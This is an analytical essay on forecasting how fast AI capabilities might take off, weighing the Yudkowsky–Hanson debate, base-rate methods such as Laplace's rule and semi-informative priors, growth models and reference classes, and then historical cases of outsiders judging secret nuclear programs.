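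These two ways of predicting correspond to the outside view, which relies on the record of similar cases, and the inside view, which relies on the causal details of the case at hand. In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky argued that which view to use depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they understood each part precisely. People planning an ordinary project tend to be too optimistic and overlook delays, so they predict better by asking how long similar projects took.

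Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI was too new for the outside view and too poorly understood for exact calculation. At best, he thought, people could reason about the causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favored one side. For example, computer chips had improved at a steady pace for decades (Moore's Law), but with human engineers designing them. If those engineers thought a million times faster, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much.

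*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, had already shown how a dispute between outside views can get stuck. Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death, and the souls of the dead must therefore exist in Hades. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and does not relight the next day. Plato answers that if people may choose their own comparisons, every manager of a late software project will compare it to projects that finished on time. Phaecrinon suggests that they argue about how life works instead, since they could then at least test their claims. Plato replies that they might just agree on something foolish, and that either of their outside views might have been more reliable. His reply is fair, because a causal story can be easy to discuss and still be wrong.

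*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, argues more narrowly that people who underestimate how long their own projects will take should correct for that known bias, but that their mistake does not show that extrapolating from past trends works in general. Hanson's case, however, relied on growth models that had been useful for understanding other economies, not on that bias.

Yudkowsky's best objection to those models, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", is that more than one concept can fit the same history. Moore's Law might describe how chips improve with each passing year, with growing investment, or with the amount of thinking that researchers do. While all the researchers are human and think at human speed, the record gives little reason to prefer one version. Once AI systems do the research, the three versions lead to very different forecasts. A concept can therefore pass every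 test on nearby cases and still fail on the distant one, if none of those tests could distinguish it from the alternatives.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson's tested concepts implied about a world in which computers had been able to run human-level researchers since 1970. Hanson pointed to a paper of his own that added machine workers to one of the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky objected that the paper assumed machine labor would get cheaper over time but left out machines that think faster than people. Hanson explained that such models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labor. Yudkowsky answered that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that a hundred times as many researchers may likewise achieve much less than the original number would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson agreed that a model could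 reasonably treat speed separately.

Yudkowsky also asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson thought testing was a matter of degree and that people should adjust their confidence accordingly. On that view, both men's arguments went beyond what anyone had tested, but Yudkowsky's had more untested steps.

### Could anyone have foreseen human intelligence?

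"Surprised by Brains" is Yudkowsky's dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligent being. Believer thinks the new apes with language will be designing complex machines within centuries. Skeptic replies that evolution needs millions of years to design anything complex, and that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing complex machines. Skeptic also expects chimpanzees to keep up, since they share 95% of their genome with these apes. Skeptic is wrong about almost everything, despite having far more evidence than Believer.

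Yudkowsky raised the same problem with Hanson, asking how he would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson said it was hard to know what evidence observers would have had then, but conceded that some "may well not have had enough to do a decent job."

This concession is important because it means a person who follows Hanson's rule can miss a real break with the past. But it does not show that Yudkowsky's method would have worked, since he wrote Believer's lines knowing what had happened. In "The First World Takeover", a post about the origin of life, he wondered whether he would have foreseen birds and humans from the first molecule that copied itself, or expected it to spread no further than its tidal pool. He also found it hard to think of any historical case in which his kind of causal reasoning had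 conflicted with simple extrapolation, so he had no record to show which does better.

Hanson's rule is a good guide to what to believe but a worse guide to what to prepare for. Suppose a thousand untested theories each predict a radical break, and one is right. Someone who rejects them all will be right about 999 of them, but the one exception could matter more than all the others. Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's work on the problem and thought somebody should be doing it even if the chance of a sudden takeover was small. He objected that people who overestimated that chance would neglect other important futures.

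### What makes an analogy carry weight

*Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, compares drawing a conclusion to crossing a river by way of an island. A geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly can use statistics to generalize from the flies in the experiment to the rest of that race. To generalize further, to all fruit flies or to other insects, the geneticist has to rely on knowledge of biology. Engelbart's team and human evolution are each a single case, so the analogies in the takeoff debate get almost no help from statistics and depend almost entirely on knowledge of the causes.

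An analogy supports a conclusion about a new case if the conclusion depends on causes that operate in both cases. People also need to check whether any difference between the cases would change the result. For example, Farah wants to open a bookshop on a street where a café has just closed. The closure is a reason to worry if few people walk down the street, since her shop would need passers-by too, but not if the café closed because its coffee was terrible.

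Engelbart's team had a head start and a set of tools that improved one another, as a future AI project might. The team took over nothing, so its case shows that those two advantages are not enough for a takeover. Hanson's broader conclusion depends on his explanation for the failure, which was that good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community. An AI project might need just as many. But people did all the thinking in Engelbart's team, whereas an AI system able to do the work of a thousand engineers might supply most of those insights itself. The analogy is therefore fairly strong for AI that assists human researchers but weak for AI that replaces them. It also does little to settle which man was right, because Yudkowsky's theory also implies that Engelbart would fail.

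Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that a fairly small change in the design of a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection got from apes to humans without any apparent slowdown. If machines' ability depends on design in a similar way, there is no reason to expect AI progress to stall near the human level. Hanson thought a fourfold difference in size was far from enough to show that improvements had not become harder to find. The analogy may also be weaker because natural selection finds improvements blindly, while engineers can look for the easy ones first and may have used up many of them by the time AI reaches human level.

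The evolution analogy is much weaker as an argument that one AI would leave all the others behind. Humans left chimpanzees behind partly because useful genes cannot easily cross from one species to another. Hanson pointed out that people copy each other's inventions, which has limited the lead of whoever innovates first, and asked what would stop AI systems from doing the same. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs shared their improvements, people could not install a better thinking algorithm in their own brains. That is a good reason to expect humans to fall behind AI systems as a group, but it does not show that one system would leave the others behind. The analogy also gives no timetable for AI progress, because the speed of evolution depends on how animals reproduce, and AI systems do not improve that way.

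Anyone using such arguments still has to check that the causes are the same. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that people don't check the abstract concepts they use. He admits there is no general method for checking them, but recommends collecting examples to see which claims hold, and comparing the conclusions that related concepts lead to. One commenter on the post doubted that experienced scholars could be trusted to do this. Before the 20th century, they wrote, medicine had plenty of respected scholars who got almost everything wrong, and it improved only when doctors began to compare their theories with experiments. A concept's long use among experts therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone has tested it.

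By 2017 Yudkowsky was worried about the opposite mistake, that some people had become so suspicious of theories that they no longer made predictions. He described a start-up founder who expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, although its customers would use the product quite differently. He wanted the founder to work out who would benefit from the product and what would make the company grow. Yudkowsky also wanted to see the plans for AI experiments before he heard the results, so that he could predict them and find out if he was wrong. Making such predictions tests a new theory on nearby cases, much as Hanson recommended.

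### Scoring the 2008 predictions

Neither man's forecast of takeoff has come due, but both made smaller predictions along the way. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was among the most capable AI systems, picks out those on which strong evidence had arrived and asks whose view would have left a believer less surprised. These are the five calls its author considered fairly easy:

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer to the truth |
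|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI come before computer simulations of scanned human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Would improvements in one AI project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
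| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that developers used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of roughly 65,000.

The author could not determine how much AI would need accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that good design could replace much of that knowledge. GPT-4's developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written, which supported Hanson's side. Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate for something like today's simple systems with very general abilities, but the author searched the book and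 could not find that argument.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson did a little better overall, and that his preference for concepts with a record of successful predictions held up well. Some commenters disagreed with individual judgments. One would have decided the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, because two language models have no good way to exchange what they know except by training on each other's output. Another thought it was too early to judge most of the questions, but credited Yudkowsky for expecting AI sooner and in a more general form, and Hanson for being right about the importance of computing power and of large projects that sell their output to the world.

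A score of three to two is very weak evidence about who forecasts better, because one of two contestants has to win at least three of five questions even if both are guessing. The questions also overlap. Hanson won both questions about sharing largely because most of the field had settled on neural networks.

Most of the results have little to do with takeoff. Cyc would have been just as likely to fail whether takeoff lasts a week or thirty years. The results on computing power and sharing are more relevant. They count against the very local explosion that Yudkowsky described in 2008, because they make it harder to believe that a program on one computer in a basement could overtake the rest of the world. But a fast takeoff could still happen at a company with enormous data centers.

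All of this evidence also comes from years when people did nearly all of the research. Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once AI systems do the research, which they have only begun to do. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is more relevant to that claim than anything in the 2008 debate, but it does not settle the question. Progress could double in speed even if *k* were well below 1, and then the gains from the loop would level off.

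## Reasoning from base rates

A homeowner can get a base rate for a kitchen renovation from the builder's past jobs, but the base rate of AI takeoffs is zero because none has ever happened. That does not prove that one never will, since the same reasoning would have ruled out the airplane the day before the Wright brothers flew. Forecasters instead estimate the chance of a new event from the number of times it has failed to happen so far, or from the base rate of a wider class of events, some of which have happened.

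### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's answer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A takeoff would begin roughly when AGI is developed.

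Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. Laplace's method treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first. Each failure makes the high values less plausible, and after *n* failures the average value of *p* is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. A forecaster gets the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the fraction of successes.

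AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By Laplace's rule of succession, seventy years without AGI make the chance for the next year 1/72, or about 1.4%. Someone who thinks serious work began only in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, would count 14 failures and get 1/16, or about 6%. After *n* years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1), so over ten years the two counts give 12% and 40%.

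The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Nobody had built AGI by 2020. Given that fact, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 with each calendar year as a trial. When Davidson instead counted each year of work by one researcher as a trial, the same fact gave a 71% chance. With large numbers of trials, the chance depends only on the ratio of future to past trials, and 71% corresponds to about two and a half times as many researcher-years from 2020 to 2036 as in all the years before.

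### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years of a project. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Treating each month as a trial, rather than each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and a forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will remain too optimistic even after decades of failure.

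Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower starting probability, based on how hard similar projects have been. He called the result a semi-informative prior (a prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence). In the simplest version, a starting probability of 1/*N* becomes 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures.

For example, a traveler arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she started with a 1/2 chance of rain each day, she should now think it is 1/12. If she started with 1/50, she should only go down to 1/60, because ten dry days are about what she expected. For the same reason, the choice between 1956 and 2012 matters much less when the starting probability is low:

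| Starting probability | Counting from | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2012 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/300 | 2012 | 0.32% | 3.1% |

Nearly everything now depends on the starting probability, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
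|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

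He had the best data on mathematical conjectures, which he considered least like AGI. For the most relevant class, he had 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 were successes, so his cautious estimate allows for failed projects missing from the list.

Davidson settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. When he counted calendar years from 1956, this gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Using weights he set by intuition, he then averaged in versions that counted researcher-years and computing power, and put a 10% weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate became 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

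Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point, since the calculation deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Evidence about capabilities has since moved forecasts earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s by early 2026.

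A more lasting result is that decades of failure to build AGI are weak evidence that it is far away. Seventy years without AGI lower a starting probability of 1/300 only to 1/370, so someone confident that AGI is far away would need a better reason.

### Growth modes

A forecast of when AGI will arrive leaves open how fast things will change afterward. To estimate that speed, Hanson (1998) used earlier accelerations of the world economy as his reference class. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived the older ones from population estimates.

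Hanson described this history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Output doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that another speed-up of this size would make the world economy double every week to every month. He thought the most likely cause would be machines that could do most human mental work. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years later it might have grown a millionfold.

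Dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks, not Hanson's one month and one week. His shorter times fit the model he preferred in 1998, in which the industrial speed-up is still under way and will end with output doubling every 6.3 years.

Hanson estimated when the next speed-up would come by counting how many times the economy doubled in each period. It doubled about nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and, by 2008, ten times under industry, so by that comparison a new period was already overdue. He also estimated that the next period would begin around 2075 if industry went through 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared.

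Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. One of them, a sum of four exponential curves, implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition about 40 years too late. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

This was a real test of growth within the industrial period, but it did not test the arrival of a new period. Hanson had only two or three past speed-ups from which to estimate the size of the next one, and the estimate depends on the model. The sum of four exponentials fits the history almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. Yet it gives a next doubling time of about 18 days to four years, while the preferred model gives 9 to 16 days.

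In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) proposed testing models like Hanson's by imagining that history had gone differently. Suppose the Industrial Revolution needed Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke that depended on Martin Luther. The date of the Industrial Revolution would then be of little use in predicting when the next such revolution will happen. They reported that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible assumptions of this kind.

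The same history also fits a single accelerating curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a model in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 9.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. His full model, which also includes random shocks, gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite, and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens.

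Output cannot become infinite, so the tiny probability mostly shows that a calculation made within a model reveals little about whether the model is right. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

An earlier forecast of this kind recently reached its predicted date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. *Good news! The world won't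 end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) found that the formula matched the real population until the 1990s. For the end of 2025, it predicted a population doubling every six months, when real growth was around 1% a year. The curve had fit three decades of new data, but it didn't account for why people have children, so it missed the fall in birth rates.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Researchers who want more than two or three cases can look at individual technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs. It measures each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress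 in five years, so the invention came 95 years early.

AI Impacts called a jump large if it amounted to at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. But the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't produce a jump of that size in image recognition accuracy either, though the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

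The 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it described its result as a loose upper bound. The figure also covers long stretches of history, so it isn't the chance of a jump during an AI takeoff. The average was 0.001 large, robust jumps a year per trend, which would mean about a 2% chance over 20 years.

Whether something counts as a jump depends on the measure and the expected trend. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern*, a giant 19th-century ship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating.

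A base rate for jumps also differs from a base rate for fast takeoffs. A large jump in AI ability would make a fast takeoff more likely, but steady growth can be fast enough by itself, as in the toy economy where AI output triples every year.

### The record of AI forecasters

Forecasters can also be a reference class. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. When someone gave a range, he usually took the midpoint.

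Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and amateurs. Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

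They had expected experts to be bad at predicting when AI will arrive. People get good at a task when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody making these predictions gets that feedback. Progress might also depend on new ideas, which are harder to schedule than work that only takes money and effort.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had looked much like the others. But all 15 failed for the same reason, which is that nobody had built human-level AI yet. Until someone does, every prediction that comes due has to fail, so these failures do not show that the remaining predictions were wrong. Someone who said in 2010 that AI would take 20 years could still be right.

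As of 2012, people had predicted AI in "about 20 years" in many different decades. If they were about equally likely to say this whether AI was near or far, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the prediction was almost no evidence either way. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, some credible forecasters, including leaders of major AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. They may also be wrong, but forecasters no longer always say that AI is 20 years away.

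### Reference class tennis

Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was no suitable reference class for extinction caused by AI. People who argue about takeoff have the opposite problem, because they can find a reference class to support almost any answer. Trading such comparisons back and forth is called "reference class tennis." *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives an imaginary exchange in which one side says that AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the other says it will be fast because the nuclear bomb was fast. They end up arguing that AI will be slow like a turtle because it has a metal case, or fast like a tiger because it is dangerous.

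The comparisons people actually use are more sensible, but they are chosen just as much to suit each person's view. Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane and AlphaGo, a Go program far stronger than earlier ones. Christiano prefers chess programs, ships, computers and world output. In 2013, Yudkowsky concluded that the available comparisons contradicted each other and that people should instead work out how self-improving AI would behave, but he still compared AI to the evolution of humans after that.

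Ana faced the same choice of reference class with her builder's records. She could find out which class predicted better after enough kitchens, but nobody can do that with AI takeoffs.

The phrase "outside view" can hide how weak a comparison is, and *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommended that people stop using it. Someone had told Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, that people have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

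Kokotajlo had heard people use the term "outside view" not only for reference classes but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people trusted the other methods because of research on reference classes. He thought all of the methods could be useful, but wanted people to name the one they were using. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which may rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's growth modes are closer to an analogy.

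One reviewer replied that people misuse many good terms, and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Another still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms, as long as nobody assumed the first kind was more scientific. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Either policy would expose guesses presented as base rates, but people would still need another way to choose a reference class.

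### Ways to choose a class

Using several reference classes keeps a single favorite from deciding the answer. Davidson did this, but he had no data on how much weight each class deserved. Averaging can also give one class nearly all the influence. The average of 1/50 and 1/3,000 is about 1/98. If the lower figure were 1/30,000, the average would still be about 1/100, so the lower estimate does little more than halve the higher one.

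Forecasters can give more weight to cases with similar causes, which excludes the turtle and the tiger. A nuclear bomb is sudden because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to keep going. If AI needs to reach a similar threshold before it can improve itself, the bomb deserves a lot of weight. If AI improves through more computing power and many small inventions, ships and chess programs are better comparisons. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about which of these is true, so they would choose different weights. But they would then be arguing about how AI improves, which people can partly check on existing systems.

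It also helps to name the reference class, and the rule for counting cases, before working out the answer, because the forecaster then cannot quietly drop a class that gives an unwelcome result. But everyone in the takeoff debate already knows that nuclear weapons arrived suddenly and that chess programs improved gradually, so choosing either class in advance almost amounts to choosing the conclusion. Someone could draw technologies at random from a long list, but would still have to decide what belongs on the list. An early commitment also doesn't make a class or a curve correct, as with the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues published 66 years before the date it predicted.

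## Historical cases of judging secret projects and untried dangers

People have often had to judge secret projects from the outside, and governments have since released enough documents about some of them to show who was right. Many of the best-recorded cases come from the early nuclear age, when the people who knew most could not speak freely.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He joined the armed forces after Germany invaded in 1941 but followed uranium research whenever he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals no longer published articles on the subject, as they regularly had before the war. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb. In April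 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

Flyorov was right about the Americans, since President Roosevelt had told his science adviser to go ahead in October 1941. His evidence was good because he knew what the journals should have looked like without a secret. Fission was among the most exciting subjects in physics, and physicists were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. The war could explain part of the silence, because many had moved to radar and other military work. American physicists had also begun to hold back papers on fission in 1940, more than a year before Roosevelt's decision. The silence was therefore strong evidence that they took the possibility of a bomb seriously, but weaker evidence that anyone was building one.

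The letter may have achieved little. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted that it would have been enough alone. Moscow already had much better and more detailed evidence. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian David Holloway explains that a spy had passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was possible, which reached Moscow in October 1941. The German army was then advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Stalin did not order even a small project until September 28, 1942. Beria could use his evidence only if he trusted the spies, whereas Flyorov had looked at the journals himself.

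### The German bomb

On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

These facts were correct, and Germany did have a uranium project. But the facts showed only that Germany could try to build a bomb, and it never tried very hard. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project involved about 1,000 people, while the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, employed more than 100,000. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing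 that Germany was not close to having a bomb.

In 1939 it was reasonable to act on the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Nobody outside the German project could see how far it had progressed, and coming second might have meant losing the war. But the American program continued after its original reason had disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he learned that Germany would not build one, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

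The Germans made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Americans. In August 1945, Heisenberg and nine other German scientists were prisoners at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima on the six o'clock news, Heisenberg thought that some dilettante had fooled the Americans into calling the weapon an atomic bomb. By the nine o'clock news, the prisoners had accepted that it was real. Heisenberg was still unclear about how much fissile material a bomb needed, and may have assumed that no one else could solve the problems his own group had failed to solve.

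### The Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, Americans wanted to know how soon the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. This was easier to answer than most questions about AI, because there was one likely rival and the Americans already knew how to build the weapon. The historian Michael Gordin collected many of their answers in an essay for issue 03 of the magazine *Asterisk*, which was about AI. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on August 29, 1949.

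| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952–1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if the work was completely secret |
| Arthur Vandenberg, US senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
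| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Even the CIA's earliest date was about ten months too late, although the agency chose it less than a year before the test. Vandenberg's first guess was too early, and within six months he had changed it to five years.

Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates, which were further from the truth. Groves had access to everything. Unlike most commentators, he knew that his organization controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. He also knew how much industry a bomb required, and he doubted that a country ruined by war could supply it.

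Groves was right that getting uranium would slow the Soviets down. According to Holloway, in August 1945 they did not know where they would find it. But hardly anyone had searched for the metal before the war, when its main use was in yellow pigment, and it turned out to be fairly common. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. Groves had treated the known supply as the whole supply. He had also not expected Stalin to put the bomb ahead of nearly everything else his people needed, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spying, though he knew more about it than the other forecasters. One of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.

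The physicists who predicted about five years came closer, but partly by luck. They thought the physics was the hard part and that Soviet scientists were good enough to do it, but the physics didn't hold the project up. A single test date is also too little evidence to conclude that people forecast better when they know less.

Many forecasters agreed on five years, which made the figure look more reliable than it was. Some meant five years until a first test, and others might have meant a working reactor or a stockpile of weapons. They were also still saying "five years" in 1948, as they had in 1945. Gordin thinks forecasts of AGI are similarly vague about what is supposed to happen. Institutional interests also affected the dates. The Air Force, which would deliver American nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, expected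 a long wait.

The Americans were much better at detecting the Soviet bomb than at predicting it. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pushed for a system to detect distant nuclear tests, which he could do without knowing when the Soviets would test a bomb. Holloway (1996) explains in *Physics Today* that the system was ready in time. President Truman was able to announce the explosion on September 23, 1949, before the Soviets had said anything about it.

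### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American analysts overestimated the Soviets instead. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The analysts had seen few launching sites, so they relied heavily on estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. Many concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy used this "missile gap" in his 1960 campaign for president.

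American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960, and the flights stopped. That August, a satellite called Corona returned the first photographs from orbit. As coverage improved, the official estimate of Soviet missile launchers fell from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 in September. Later evidence put the real number at about four, while the United States had several dozen.

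The analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build many missiles, but Khrushchev had decided to build only a few of the first model, which was large and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for a better one. His boasts were weak evidence because he had a reason to make them whether or not they were true. In 1947, the Soviet foreign minister similarly hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, almost two years before the first Soviet test.

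### Limits and intentions

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment to find out how much protection secrecy gave. The laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified sources. Analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever country might get nuclear weapons next. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

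According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified documents on the experiment, the laboratory tried hard to keep hints from the physicists. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrows might have told them they were on the wrong track. They chose a harder design than necessary, partly because it appealed to them more. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The supervisor, James Frank, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

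The experiment showed that a country could design a bomb without stolen blueprints, but it did not test whether any three physicists could do so. Frank placed the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they used the laboratory's computers. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb could work. They had no plutonium, and an appendix to their report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about 60 million dollars, plus 10 million a year to run them.

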